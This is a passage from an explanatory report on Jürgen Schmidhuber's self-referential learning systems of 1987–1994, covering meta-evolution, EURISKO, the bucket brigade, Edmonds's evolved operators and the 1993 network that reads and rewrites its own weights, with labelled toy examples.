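# Self-referential learning systems, 1987–1994: learners meant to improve their own learning

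## What it means for a learning algorithm to be learned

A self-referential learning system is a computer program that learns from experience and can read and change all of its own adjustable parts, including the parts that do the reading and changing. Between 1987 and 1994 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich and for a time at the University of Colorado at Boulder, proposed several such systems. He wanted machines that would improve how they learn, and then improve how they make those improvements. In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (1987), he asked that a learner treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies it uses to solve it. He added that one would not want to stop after the first round of improvement.

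An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects another. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, describe the weights as the network's program, which in many traditional networks stays fixed after training. The learning algorithm is the procedure that changes the weights in response to experience. In ordinary machine learning, a person writes this algorithm, and nothing that happens to the network changes it.

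### One unit and two Boolean functions

In a made-up example, a single unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, using weights w₁ and w₂ and an adjustable constant b, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. The unit has to learn a Boolean function, a rule that gives 0 or 1 for each of the four possible input pairs. The first function is AND (output 1 only if both inputs are 1), which the unit can compute with weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −1.5. It then has to learn OR (output 1 if at least one input is 1), and the hope is that it will need fewer examples than it did for AND.

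The usual way to find such weights is gradient descent: work out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. For this the unit needs a graded output o between 0 and 1 in place of the sharp threshold. If d is the correct answer and the error is E = ½(d − o)², the rule reads

w ← w − η ∂E/∂w

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With the common S-shaped (logistic) output function, the change to w₁ comes to η(d − o)·o(1 − o)·x₁. It is worth keeping this expression in view, because the question of what a learner may change about its own learning is, in this example, a question about which pieces of the expression can move.

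The expression also does some credit assignment, which means deciding which earlier change deserves the credit or blame for a later result. If x₁ was 0, w₁ did not contribute to the wrong answer, so the formula leaves it unchanged. Assigning credit is fairly easy when the cause and the error belong to the same example, but much harder when a change made while learning AND starts to matter only halfway through learning OR, after hundreds of other changes.

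A genetic algorithm does not need derivatives. It keeps a population of candidate solutions (here, many different triples of w₁, w₂ and b), scores them all, and produces the next generation from the better ones by random mutation and by crossover, which combines parts of two candidates. In 1986, before the thesis, Schmidhuber, Dickmanns and Winklhofer used one to evolve Prolog programs for simple tasks. Schmidhuber later wrote in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994) that he began looking for ways to have better mutation and crossover steps learned because he was dissatisfied with the "trivial" ones.

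Suppose the unit has been trained on three of the four rows of AND, all with the answer 0. Only two of the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs fit these rows, AND and the function that is always 0, and they differ on the fourth row. The choice between them therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favour some solutions before training. Gradient descent from weights of zero favours the function that is always 0. The three examples push the weights and the constant down, so the unit's output for (1, 1) falls below one half, which is wrong for AND. The wiring also introduces a bias, since no choice of two weights and a constant can produce exclusive-or (1 if exactly one input is 1).

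The 1994 report opens with a general version of this difficulty. Suppose a learner is shown part of a randomly chosen relation between bit strings and tested on the rest. Schmidhuber argues that in almost all cases, the shortest program that produces the test answers is about as long as the answers, and access to the training examples does not make it shorter, so the learner has nothing to generalise from. Learning works in practice because the problems people care about have regularities, which makes them very untypical of all possible problems. On his account, every earlier learning system exploited the particular kind of regularity its design favoured and could not exploit whatever regularities a new task offered.

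The main reason to make the learning algorithm itself learnable is that a learner that meets many related problems could then pick up the bias that suits them. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) uses "shifts of inductive bias" to mean changes in the learner's policy, which is whatever determines what it does next. The counting argument still applies, however. If OR had nothing in common with AND, learning how to learn on OR would not help with AND. The 1994 report includes a similar caveat, that one can always construct an environment "cruel" enough to make past experience useless.

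### Changing the rate, the rule, or the rule-changer

*Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, 2001) defines meta-learning as a system that "improves or discovers a learning algorithm". The term covers learning that changes the learning algorithm and not only the solution to a task.

By that definition, learning a second task faster is not by itself evidence of meta-learning. Our unit will probably learn OR quickly after AND because the weights it learned for AND are already right and only the constant has to move, from −1.5 to −0.5. The learning algorithm does not change. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn*, a retrospective on his own work, Schmidhuber (2020) complains that people confuse this kind of transfer with meta-learning, and points out that standard networks learn new images faster after training on other images. To test our unit for meta-learning,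 we could reset its weights to their starting values before OR begins. Any speed-up that remains must come from a change in how it learns.

The smallest change is to adjust the learning rate η and leave the update expression as it is. One trains the unit on AND and OR at several learning rates and keeps the rate that needed the fewest examples. The search could be done by hand or by a genetic algorithm, and the 1994 report mentions genetic algorithms that adjust the learning rates of neural networks in this way. This improves learning by changing only one number, so an update rule that is badly suited to Boolean functions remains badly suited at every learning rate.

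A further step is to learn the rule itself by replacing the whole expression with an adjustable function F(x, o, d; φ). This function takes the input, the output and the correct answer and returns the change to the weight, and φ is a list of numbers that determine what F does. An outer procedure trains φ on many Boolean functions, scoring each version of F by how fast the unit learns with it. The best-scoring F may look nothing like gradient descent. *Learning to learn by gradient descent* (2016) traces the idea of learned updates to work by Bengio and colleagues from 1990 and 1995. F changes w₁ and w₂, but only the outer procedure, which a person wrote, can change φ.

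The remaining option is to remove the division between w and φ. The learner then has one set of adjustable parts. Some compute answers and some compute changes, and the changes can apply to any part, including those that compute changes. This is what "self-referential" means. In *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, Schmidhuber (1993) withholds the word from earlier designs, including one of his own, in which one network learned to set the weights of another, because those designs always had some weights that only ordinary gradient descent could alter.

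A single unit cannot do any of this, because it retains nothing of an example once it has produced an answer. The 1993 design therefore uses a recurrent network, in which the units' activity at one time step feeds into the units at the next, so the network's output can depend on earlier inputs. Such a network can be given the rows of AND one after another, then the rows of OR, with its own errors as extra inputs. Schmidhuber remarks in the retrospective that a network that receives no information about its errors or rewards cannot learn a better way of using them. When a network has both memory and error signals, running it can itself amount to a learning algorithm.

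Generality creates two problems that already appear in the toy example. The first is that the reset check no longer works, because the same weights now hold both the solution to AND and the way of learning, so resetting them erases both. The remaining test is how fast the system learns new functions whose solutions do not resemble the old ones. The second problem is training. *Learning to learn by gradient descent* describes the self-modifying networks of 1992 and 1993 as perhaps the most general approach to meta-learning, but notes that this generality makes their learning rules very difficult to train.

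### The regress of levels

Suppose one settles for a learned rule F. Call the learning of AND and OR level 0, and the outer procedure that improves F level 1. Level 1 is a meta-level, meaning that its purpose is to improve the learning on the level below. But level 1 is also a learning algorithm, with its own step sizes and inductive bias, and if a hand-written algorithm was not good enough for level 0, it is hard to see why one should be good enough for level 1. One can add a level 2 to improve level 1, but the same objection applies to level 2. However many levels one adds, the top level is still written by a person, and the system cannot improve it.

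Each higher level also needs much more computation. Suppose, for illustration, that learning one Boolean function takes 1,000 weight changes. Judging one version of F then takes at least 1,000. If level 1 tries a hundred versions before settling on one, judging one way of running level 1 takes 100,000 weight changes, and judging one way of running level 2, with a hundred trials of its own, takes ten million. The computation multiplies like this in any such stack unless the levels share their evidence. Credit assignment also becomes harder, because changes at higher levels take longer to produce the results by which to judge them.

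Schmidhuber makes this kind of objection to the usual two-level methods. In a footnote to the 1994 report he writes that the additional level "typically just defers the credit assignment problem", and he criticises a meta-level version of universal search on the same grounds. Universal search is Leonid Levin's method of trying out programs in an order that favours short and fast ones. Schmidhuber acknowledges that others had aimed higher. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that used explicit rules of thumb, reportedly discovered some rules of thumb for discovering rules of thumb, and the 1987 thesis names it as a source of ideas. Schmidhuber judged that Eurisko and similar systems left much of their own behaviour unmodifiable, or had no convincing way to assign credit across the whole system, or both.

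In this period Schmidhuber tried two approaches. The first was meta-evolution, which keeps the stack of learning levels but lets it grow without a fixed height. In the thesis, this is a hierarchy of programs that modify the programs below them. The second was to have a single level act on itself, so that whatever improves the solutions can also improve how it makes those improvements. The thesis includes a first version of this, called PSALM (prototypical self-referential associating learning mechanism), and the weight-rewriting network of 1993 and the reward-driven program of 1994 take the same approach. In the 1994 report, he says that explicitly creating meta-levels and meta-meta-levels had come to seem "unnatural", and that the goal became to collapse them all into one.

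Some parts of the system stay fixed even when the levels are collapsed. Schmidhuber writes in 1993 that "There is no way of making everything adaptive", because the system must always favour algorithms that lead to good evaluations, and it must not be allowed to change that rule. The 1994 system also has a part that decides which self-changes stay, and he labels it unmodifiable. "Self-referential" therefore has to mean access to all the *adjustable* parts. It is fair to ask of each design how much its fixed parts limit the learner.

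### What was built, and when

In these papers, Schmidhuber discusses what a design could do in principle in much the same tone as what a program did, so readers can easily lose track of what happened on a computer. This report uses three terms to mark the difference. A design was *run* if someone executed it and reported results. It was *specified* if its author defined it in full, in equations or instructions that a programmer could follow, but did not report executing it. It was *sketched* if its author described it only in outline.

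The terms apply to designs, not whole documents, and "run" does not mean "worked as hoped". The thesis illustrates both points. Its abstract reports an implemented language that could refer to and extend itself, along with a few empirical results, but adds that these results "are not suited to show concrete cases of self-reference" because the available machines were too weak to make such cases likely.

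The documents, in order:

- 14 May 1987: Schmidhuber's diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, 62 pages long, with the subtitle "the meta-meta-meta...-hook".
- November 1992: *Steps towards "self-referential" learning*, technical report CU-CS-627-92 of the University of Colorado at Boulder. Csordás, Irie and colleagues (2022), in their slides for *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, date the idea of the self-referential network to this report.
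- 1993: three short conference papers on one and the same network, *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* (San Francisco), *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (Amsterdam) and *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change Algorithm* (Brighton). The network was specified and not run. The Amsterdam and Brighton papers call their contents a "thought experiment", and the Brighton paper leaves experiments "for the future".
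- 24 November 1994, revised and extended 31 January 1995: *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, technical report FKI-198-94 of the Technical University of Munich. This system was run, on two toy problems, and Schmidhuber (1999), in *A General Method for Incremental Self-Improvement and Multi-agent Learning in Unrestricted Environments*, later built a book chapter partly on the report.

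## The 1987 thesis: learners stacked in levels, then one level acting on itself

The thesis followed Schmidhuber's project with Dickmanns and Winklhofer, which used a genetic algorithm to evolve programs in Prolog, a language in which a program is a list of facts and if-then rules. They did the work for an advanced practical course at the Technical University of Munich. Schmidhuber dates their report to 1986, while Langdon, in *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for D Dickmanns*, gives 1987. Schmidhuber adds that by 1995 people would have classified the method as genetic programming.

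A genetic algorithm working on the two-input unit can only find better values for three numbers, while a Prolog program can keep growing by adding rules. Prolog is also a universal language, meaning that any computable procedure can be written in it, so the candidates include programs that take another program as input and return an altered version of it. The thesis depends on such programs.

The project's way of altering programs was fixed. Mutation and crossover change a program without regard to what its parts do. Suppose the task is exclusive-or, and the search has found x₁ OR x₂, which is wrong on only one of the four rows, (1, 1). A programmer would add a condition that excludes that row, which gives (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂). Random mutation may produce that edit by chance, but it is no more likely to do so on the thousandth task than on the first. Schmidhuber wanted a search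 that would get better at making such edits.

### Meta-evolution

Schmidhuber's first scheme for this was meta-evolution. This account is based on the abstract of *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* and on his summaries from 1995 and 2020.

Meta-evolution arranges programs in pools. The bottom pool holds programs that attempt the task. The pool above it holds modifiers, which are programs that take one or more programs from the bottom pool and return a new one. Ordinary mutation and crossover are two possible modifiers, but this pool can evolve others. A third pool holds programs that modify the modifiers, and so on. Schmidhuber describes a "potentially infinite hierarchy" of genetic algorithms, in which the higher ones are meant to construct construction strategies.

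Only the bottom pool interacts with the task, so the reward for every other pool has to come from it. As a made-up example, suppose two modifiers each take two programs, E and F. One returns E AND F, and the other returns E AND NOT F. Applying both modifiers to three pairs of programs gives the following scores on exclusive-or, counted in correct truth-table rows out of four.

| E, the program to change | F, the second program | Score of E | Score of E AND F | Score of E AND NOT F |
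|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| x₁ | x₂ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| x₂ | x₁ OR x₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On average, a program loses one row when the modifier E AND F changes it and gains two thirds of a row when E AND NOT F does. Selection in the second pool would therefore keep E AND NOT F, and the system would use it more often. Suppose the third pool contains a program that inserts a NOT before a modifier's second input, and that this program turned E AND F into E AND NOT F. Its reward depends on the resulting improvement of one and two thirds rows. The system has passed credit two levels up from the task, and at each level the credit measures how much a program improved the level below.

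This would be meta-learning in the strict sense, because the procedure that produces new programs has changed. The reset check also works on this design: one can empty the bottom pool, start a new task with the evolved modifiers still in place, and see whether the search is faster. It may well not be, because E AND NOT F suits exclusive-or, where several of the near misses output 1 too often. E OR F would do better on a task whose near misses output 0 too often.

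Schmidhuber's summaries do not specify when the system adds a new pool or how long it watches a modifier before rewarding it, and they contain no results. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, places the scheme in the second section of the thesis and describes it as genetic programming applied to itself, with a meta-level, a meta-meta-level and further levels above. The abstract mentions an implementation and empirical results only for the thesis's other scheme, so it is unclear whether Schmidhuber ever ran meta-evolution. When Schmidhuber (2017) calls the thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI", he is making a claim about a design.

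### The cost of scoring a modifier

The amount of computation needed depends greatly on how long the system evaluates each modifier. The most thorough way to judge a modifier is to use it for a complete evolutionary run on the bottom pool and measure how good the programs become.

The computation multiplies with each level added to the stack. Suppose, for illustration, that a run at any level tries 1,000 candidates, and that scoring a modifier takes a full run on the level below. Two levels then require a million evaluations, three require a billion, and n levels require 1,000ⁿ. At a hundred evaluations per second, also a hypothetical figure, one level takes ten seconds, two take just under three hours, three about 116 days and four about 317 years.

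A hierarchy that scores its modifiers this way therefore cannot grow very far. Even with only 100 evaluations per run, four levels would require a hundred million evaluations.

The table above used a method that needs much less computation. It scored each modifier on its immediate offspring, which took three new programs and twelve row checks. Every level can share the same evidence, because each test of a new program counts toward the scores of the program, the modifier that produced it, and whatever produced that modifier. The computation then grows roughly by addition instead of multiplication.

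The saving makes credit assignment less accurate. Some edits lower a program's score at first but make a much better program possible three edits later, and scoring on immediate offspring marks those edits as harmful. The three-row table cannot show how serious this problem is, because that depends on how often bad programs lead to good ones.

### Edmonds's trial with two evolving levels

About ten years after the thesis, Bruce Edmonds of Manchester Metropolitan University tried the method that needs less computation. In *Meta-Genetic Programming*, he evolved a population of solutions together with a population of operators, his word for modifiers. He credits an earlier proposal by Teller and does not cite Schmidhuber, so his experiment is evidence about evolved operators in general, not a run of the 1987 scheme.

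His candidate solutions were logical expressions in tree form, built from AND, OR and NOT. The operators were also trees. An operator received two expressions, each with one position marked at random. Each leaf of the operator tree stood for one of the two expressions, marked either at its random position or at its root. The inner nodes could move the mark up or down, cut away everything above it, or replace the marked part of one expression with the marked part of the other. In this language, half of a standard crossover took three nodes, and copying an expression unchanged took one.

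Edmonds's initial trials failed. To find out why, he generated 200 random operators and applied each to 50 pairs from a population of 10,000 random expressions. He scored the expressions before and after on the three-input even parity problem, where the correct answer is 1 if an even number of inputs are 1. The average score rose from 4.01 to 4.06, slightly less than selection alone would have achieved. The standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.64 to 0.58, and the average depth of the expressions fell from 7 to 6.15. The operators were making the population more uniform, but evolutionary search depends on variety.

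Operators equivalent to half a crossover did worse than the average operator on immediate improvement, multiplying scores by about 0.98, but they were good at preserving variety. Edmonds took this as a sign that the average short-term gain may matter less than occasionally finding a much better solution while keeping the population varied. A system that rewards modifiers for immediate gain would therefore tend to discard ordinary crossover, which most people in the field use by default.

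Edmonds dealt with this by hand. He removed three elements from the operator language because operators without them preserved more variety. He also had to adjust the reward. An operator's basic score was the average proportional change in the fitness of the expressions it acted on. An operator that only copied its input scored exactly 1, and most operators that changed their input scored below 1, so the copying operators quickly took over. Edmonds heavily discounted their scores, averaged all scores over three generations, and started every new operator with a score of 1.

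With these changes he compared his method with standard genetic programming on four-input parity, whose truth table has 16 rows. Both methods used 600 expressions, and his added 200 operators, which he estimated would increase the running time per generation by about a third. In the best of six runs, his method found a perfect solution after 36 generations, 28,800 evaluations and 1,050 minutes. The best of six standard runs took 93 generations, 55,800 evaluations and 2,380 minutes on the same computer, so evolving the operators saved more time than it added.

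This is encouraging but thin evidence. Edmonds calls the two best runs typical, but he gives no averages over the six, and parity was the only problem he tried. Standard genetic programming was ahead early in the run and kept more variety. Part of what the operators learned was just to make expressions bigger. One of his example operators grafts a whole expression into itself, which would turn x₁ AND x₂ into x₁ AND (x₁ AND x₂). Growth helps on parity because larger expressions include many more good solutions. When Edmonds limited the depth of the candidates to 14, his method stopped making progress as soon as they reached the limit, after about 40 generations.

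Edmonds concluded that the technique was brittle and would probably be more so with further levels. He guessed that it might help on difficult problems but do worse on simple ones, where standard genetic programming benefits from needing so little computation. In the made-up figures, a second level is practical if it adds a third to the computation for each generation, but not if it multiplies that computation by a thousand. However, Edmonds could only get the practical version to work by repairing its credit assignment himself.

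Here too, the top level was fixed. It was a third population of ten operators (nine copies of half a crossover and one that copied its input), which modified the 200 evolving ones. Edmonds remarks that any such sequence of populations has to end either with a fixed population or with one that acts on itself.

### EURISKO: rules of thumb about rules of thumb

The abstract of *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* lists two sources of ideas for the thesis. The first is neural networks, genetic algorithms and similar general methods, and the second is symbolic learning programs. Schmidhuber's examples of the second are EURISKO, a program already well known in 1987 in which rules acted on rules, and a related program called CYRANO.

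Lenat built EURISKO as the successor to AM, a program that used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to look for interesting mathematical concepts. People had to write any new heuristics for AM. According to a University of Auckland text on learning robots, AM's approach proved not good enough, and EURISKO was an attempt to go further by making generalisations and growing new algorithms. Lenat wrote EURISKO in Lisp, a language in which programs have the same form as data, so one heuristic can examine and edit another.

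Two made-up heuristics show what this allows. The first is "If an operation takes two inputs, see what happens when both are the same." Applied to addition, it leads to doubling. The second is "If a heuristic applies often but seldom helps, write a narrower version of it." Applied to the first heuristic, it might produce a version restricted to operations on numbers. Applied to itself, it might produce a version that waits until a heuristic has failed twenty times before narrowing it. With that last edit, the system changes how it improves its heuristics without needing a separate meta-level.

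In a single footnote, Schmidhuber later complained that every earlier approach he knew of, including EURISKO, left too much unmodifiable or lacked convincing global credit assignment. He did not say which fault he found in EURISKO, or where. He was also applying his own standard, since his example of a convincing strategy was the top level of his 1994 system.

For a program of this type, the first part of the charge would mean that the heuristics can be edited but the code that chooses which one to try next cannot. The program could then improve its heuristics but not how it uses them. The second part concerns credit. Suppose the narrowing heuristic edits forty others, and a week later the program finds a valuable concept. The program has to divide the credit among the heuristic that found the concept, the edit that shaped that heuristic, and the narrowing heuristic that made the edit. A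 number recording each heuristic's worth can store the result, but the program still needs a way to calculate it.

### One pool instead of many

The thesis's other scheme removes the pools. In 1995 Schmidhuber called explicit meta-levels unnatural but gave no other argument for the change. The example of the two modifiers suggests why one might agree. With separate pools, a programmer has to sort programs into levels in advance, although a program such as "insert a NOT before the second input" could edit a bottom-level expression just as well as a modifier. And a useful way of editing found in the second pool has to be found again in the third.

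In the abstract, Schmidhuber instead suggests that a system can probably learn at the meta-level only if it applies some of its first strategies to themselves, so that more elaborate and suitable ones can evolve. He says the system needs an initial representation of itself that lets it inspect and manipulate all of its relevant parts. It also needs some kind of evolutionary pressure, so that it organises itself in a way that makes sense in its environment.

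Schmidhuber opens the abstract by claiming that a small number of algorithms cannot capture the essence of learning. In his view, a learner needs a large collection of strategies, each suited to particular circumstances and each using what the learner already has to acquire more. He considered these strategies and the conditions for using them too rich for anyone to write by hand, so the system had to learn them. He linked the idea to the psychologist Jean Piaget's model of equilibration, in which children learn using mental structures and revise those structures when new experience does not fit them.

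Schmidhuber called systems of this kind SALMs and called his prototypes in the thesis PSALMs. He describes PSALMs as an early form of reinforcement learning because they learn to maximise payoff. In reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards for its behaviour but is not given the correct answers.

Another made-up example, a small rule system, shows the difference from meta-evolution most clearly. Rule 1 is "if the light is on, press the lever." Rule 2 is "if a rule has earned payoff, write a copy of it with one condition removed." When rule 2 acts on rule 1, the system gains a rule that presses the lever whether or not the light is on, which is ordinary learning. When rule 2 acts on itself, the system gains a rule that copies and loosens other rules even if they have earned nothing. This changes the learning algorithm, in this case probably for the worse. Both changes use the same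 rule and the same storage. The design no longer fixes the number of meta-levels, which depends only on how often rules happen to act on rules that act on rules.

Edmonds sketched a version of his own system in which a single population would act on itself, but left it for further research. He thought it unlikely that the operators best suited to evolving solutions would also be the best for evolving operators, because the two jobs differ. This objection is strong against a population whose members each act the same way on everything. It is weaker against rules with conditions, since a rule can begin with "if the thing to edit is itself a rule that edits". With such rules, a single-level system can separate the levels again wherever that helps, but it has to learn the conditions, whereas a stacked system has the separation built in.

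He also observed that such a population would need careful fitness allocation, and suggested a mechanism like the bucket brigade. The bibliography entry for *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* lists "bucket brigade" as a keyword, alongside SALM and PSALM.

### The bucket brigade

John Holland, the computer scientist who introduced genetic algorithms, devised the bucket brigade for systems of if-then rules that compete to act. It gives early actions in a chain part of the credit for a reward that arrives at the end. Each rule has a strength, which affects how likely it is to win the next competition. Whenever a rule fires, it passes a fixed fraction of its strength to the rule whose action created the situation it responded to. The last rule in the chain receives the reward from the environment.

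Take three rules, A, B and C, that fire in that order. A opens a door, B walks through it and C picks up a prize worth 50. Each rule begins with a strength of 100 and pays one tenth of its strength each time the chain runs. A has no predecessor, so its payment simply leaves the system. The strength of B then changes by the rule

S_B ← S_B − 0.1·S_B + 0.1·S_C

and A follows the same rule with B as its successor. C loses a tenth of its strength and gains 50. Using the strengths at the start of each pass gives these figures.

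| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After pass 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| After pass 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| After pass 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |

On the first pass only C gains. B gains on the second, because C's payment is now larger, and A gains on the third. If the chain keeps running, all three approach a strength of 500, where a tenth of C's strength equals the prize. Because every payment passes between neighbours, the system never has to store the whole chain or work out which action was responsible.

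This makes the method attractive for a system without levels. A rule that edits another rule is one more link in the chain, and the system can credit it like any other. The system needs no separate scoring run, so it avoids the thousandfold increase in computation that each extra level would bring.

Neither the abstract nor Schmidhuber's later summaries explain how PSALMs divided their payoff, so saying that they used Holland's rule in exactly this form would be a guess. But the example shows why a chain of payments fits self-modification badly. Suppose that instead of opening a door, A rewrites B once so that B walks in the right direction from then on. On every later pass, B fires because the door is open, and its payment goes to whatever opened the door. A receives nothing, although the system earns its payoff only because of that rewrite. B could pay A a share permanently, but the designer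 would then have to decide how large the share is, how much of it A passes to a rule that once rewrote A, and how to divide the share when two rules have edited B.

Even when credit does reach the right rule, it needs several passes through the same chain, and a self-modification may change the chain before those passes are complete. The method also never compares the whole system's reward before an edit with its reward afterwards. It is a local method, and Schmidhuber repeatedly used the word "global" for what he lacked.

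### What came of the self-extending language

The language that Schmidhuber implemented for *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* illustrated this collapsed approach. Programs in it could refer to the language's own parts and add to them, and he put pressure on the language to organise itself. PSALMs therefore count as "run", but only barely, since by his own account the few results contain no concrete case of self-reference.

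The abstract's mention of "semantic" self-reference hints at a distinction that helps explain the qualification. It is easy to let a language refer to itself by adding an instruction that reads or writes rules, and random programs will soon contain that instruction. It is much harder for a program to arise that uses the instruction to examine how the system learns and improve it. The natural reading is that the 1987 language made self-reference possible, but the experiments did not produce a program that used it this way.

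Schmidhuber blamed the weak machines, and he presented the thesis more as inspiration than as practical guidance. Weak machines are plausibly part of the explanation, because useful self-modifying programs are rare among random ones and a student in 1987 would not have had enough computer time to test many candidates.

Eight years later Schmidhuber gave another explanation, that the collapsed systems of 1987 had lacked a convincing global strategy for assigning credit. He made the same criticism of EURISKO. Both explanations can be true, but they imply different results on a faster computer. If the only shortage was machine capacity, the same language should have succeeded. If the system could not tell which self-changes had helped, more speed would mostly have produced more self-changes, including more harmful ones. The few results from 1987 are not enough to decide between the two. Edmonds's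 copying operators suggest that credit assignment is a real problem even with only two levels, since more computer time would just have let them take over sooner. Schmidhuber's later work took up credit assignment, and in 1994 he settled on a fixed rule that keeps only those self-changes that were followed by faster reward.

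## The 1993 network that reads and rewrites its own weights

With the 1987 rule language, Schmidhuber could not reliably tell which self-change had improved the results. A neural network makes this easier, at least in theory, because gradient descent can train every weight. As Schmidhuber points out in his 2020 retrospective, gradient descent can also train a network whose outputs control another network's weights, so the first network can learn to make better changes.

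### One network that changes another's weights

He first tried this with two networks. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, describes a slow network S whose outputs change the weights of a fast network F. Both are feedforward networks, in which activity passes from inputs to outputs and no unit keeps anything from one time step to the next. At each step F computes its output with its current weights, and then S changes those weights:

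new weight = squash(old weight + change from S)

In the experiments, the squashing function was a steep S-shaped curve that kept each weight between 0 and 1. It also let each weight of F store one bit for as long as the task required, because when S output no change, weights above one half drifted towards 1 and those below it drifted towards 0.

Fast weights are weights that a network changes while it processes an input sequence. *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992), the journal version of this work, used the term. Fast weights were attractive because they could store more information than an ordinary recurrent network holds in the activity of its units, since most networks have many more weights than units. Möller and Thrun had published almost the same update rule in 1990. Schmidhuber added an exact gradient for inputs and targets that vary over time.

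Klaus Bergner, a student in Munich, ran two experiments. In one, F received a random stream of events A, B and C and had to switch on its output whenever B occurred for the first time since the last A. F cannot do this with fixed weights, because B always produces the same output. The trained system can do it if S raises the weight from F's B input after an A and lowers it after a B. The system met the criterion, an error of at most 0.05 for 100 steps in a row, within 300 steps.

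The other task was to remember where a car was parked. S received signals for three parking slots along with three random distractors, and F had to indicate the right slot when a "where is my car?" input switched on. The task took up to 6,000 steps.

In the simplest design, S has one output unit for each weight of F. If F has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, S needs 10,000 output units. Schmidhuber's alternative gives S one output unit for each unit of F, or 200 in this example, and changes each weight by the product of the two outputs for the units it connects. This design solved the A-and-B task within 800 steps. It limits the weight changes S can make in a single step, since 200 numbers cannot specify 10,000 independent changes.

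These systems worked on small tasks, but they were not self-referential in Schmidhuber's sense. In the parking system, S has six inputs and three outputs, so it has 18 connections, while F has only three. S changes F's three weights from moment to moment, but only ordinary gradient descent can change S's own 18 weights.

### More weights than units

From 1992 he used one network for both jobs, so that the weights that produce changes are among the weights that can change. The network is recurrent and fully connected: every unit, including the inputs, sends a connection to every non-input unit. With n_I input units and n_y non-input units, the number of connections is

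n_conn = (n_I + n_y) · n_y

This makes it impossible to give every weight its own output unit. For example, a network with three inputs and four other units has 7 × 4 = 28 connections. Adding 28 units to control them makes 32 non-input units and 35 × 32 = 1,120 connections. With 1,120 control units, the network would have about 1.27 million connections. In a footnote to the San Francisco paper, Schmidhuber notes that one "always would end up with more weights than units".

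He solved this by numbering the connections, much as a computer numbers its memory cells. Each connection gets a binary address, and a small group of units holds the address of the connection to use. Ten such units can point to any of 1,024 connections. Adding an address unit also adds connections, but it doubles the number of addresses, so the addresses soon outnumber the connections.

A small network with three inputs and 24 other units shows how the parts fit together.

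| Units | Number | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Normal input | 1 | Receives the input for the task |
| eval | 1 | Receives the error the output made one step earlier |
| val | 1 | Receives the value of the weight the network is reading |
| Normal output | 1 | Gives the answer |
| Hidden | 2 | Do intermediate computations |
| Analysing | 10 | Hold the address of the weight to read |
| Modifying | 10 | Hold the address of the weight to change |
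| Delta (Δ) | 1 | Gives the size and sign of the change |

The first three rows are inputs. The network has 27 × 24 = 648 connections, and ten address bits are enough to cover them because they give 1,024 addresses. Nine bits would be too few, since a version with nine analysing and nine modifying units would have 550 connections but only 512 addresses.

The analysing, modifying and delta units, which the network uses for self-modification, receive 567 of its 648 connections, or 87.5%. This share falls as the network grows. With 100 hidden units instead of two, the addresses need 15 bits and the share is about 23%.

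Addressing also makes the network slow, because reading every weight once takes 648 steps. Schmidhuber thought it straightforward to devise versions that change several weights at once, and pointed out that binary addresses are far from the most compact choice. In theory, one real-valued unit could encode simultaneous changes to all the weights, but this would need unlimited precision, which no practical machine has. He knew of no biological evidence that brains can address single synapses. Still, he did not think this made the network's self-reference fundamentally different from a person's, because the network has no concept of its nth weight either and can only find activity patterns that affect that weight.

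### Reading, writing and the error

Let y_k(t) be the activity of unit k at time t, and w_kl(t) the weight of the connection from unit l to unit k. A non-input unit works as in any recurrent network:

y_k(t+1) = f( Σ_l w_kl(t) · y_l(t) )

The sum covers all 27 units, and f is the unit's activation function. The weights have a time index because they can change at every step, whereas in an ordinary network they would stay the same throughout the sequence.

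To read a weight, the network sets its analysing units to an address. The val input then receives

val(t+1) = Σ_ij g( ‖ana(t) − adr(w_ij)‖² ) · w_ij(t)

where ana(t) is the list of the ten analysing activities, adr(w_ij) is the address of a connection, and the double bars denote the ordinary distance between them. The function g is 1 when the distance is zero and falls off quickly as the distance grows. If g has a narrow peak, almost the whole sum comes from the one connection whose address matches.

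Writing works in the same way, with the modifying units choosing the connection and the delta unit supplying the amount:

w_ij(t+1) = w_ij(t) + Δ(t) · g( ‖adr(w_ij) − mod(t)‖² )

The activation function of the delta unit has to allow positive and negative values, so that weights can go down as well as up. Finally, the eval input receives the difference between the target d and the output o from the step before:

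eval(t+1) = d(t) − o(t), or 0 if there was no target

A network with several outputs has one eval unit for each. Because eval is an ordinary input, it connects to every non-input unit, including the delta unit. If the connection from eval to delta has a weight of 0.5, an error of 0.6 produces a change of 0.3 in the weight whose address the modifying units hold. The network's own activity thus carries out an error-correcting learning rule.

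The network takes several steps to read a weight and act on its value. If the analysing units hold an address at step t, the value arrives at t+1 and can influence the modifying and delta units at t+2. The changed weight is in place from t+3 and first affects another unit's activity at t+4. The design therefore holds each input constant for a block of steps, giving the network time to compute and change its weights before the next input.

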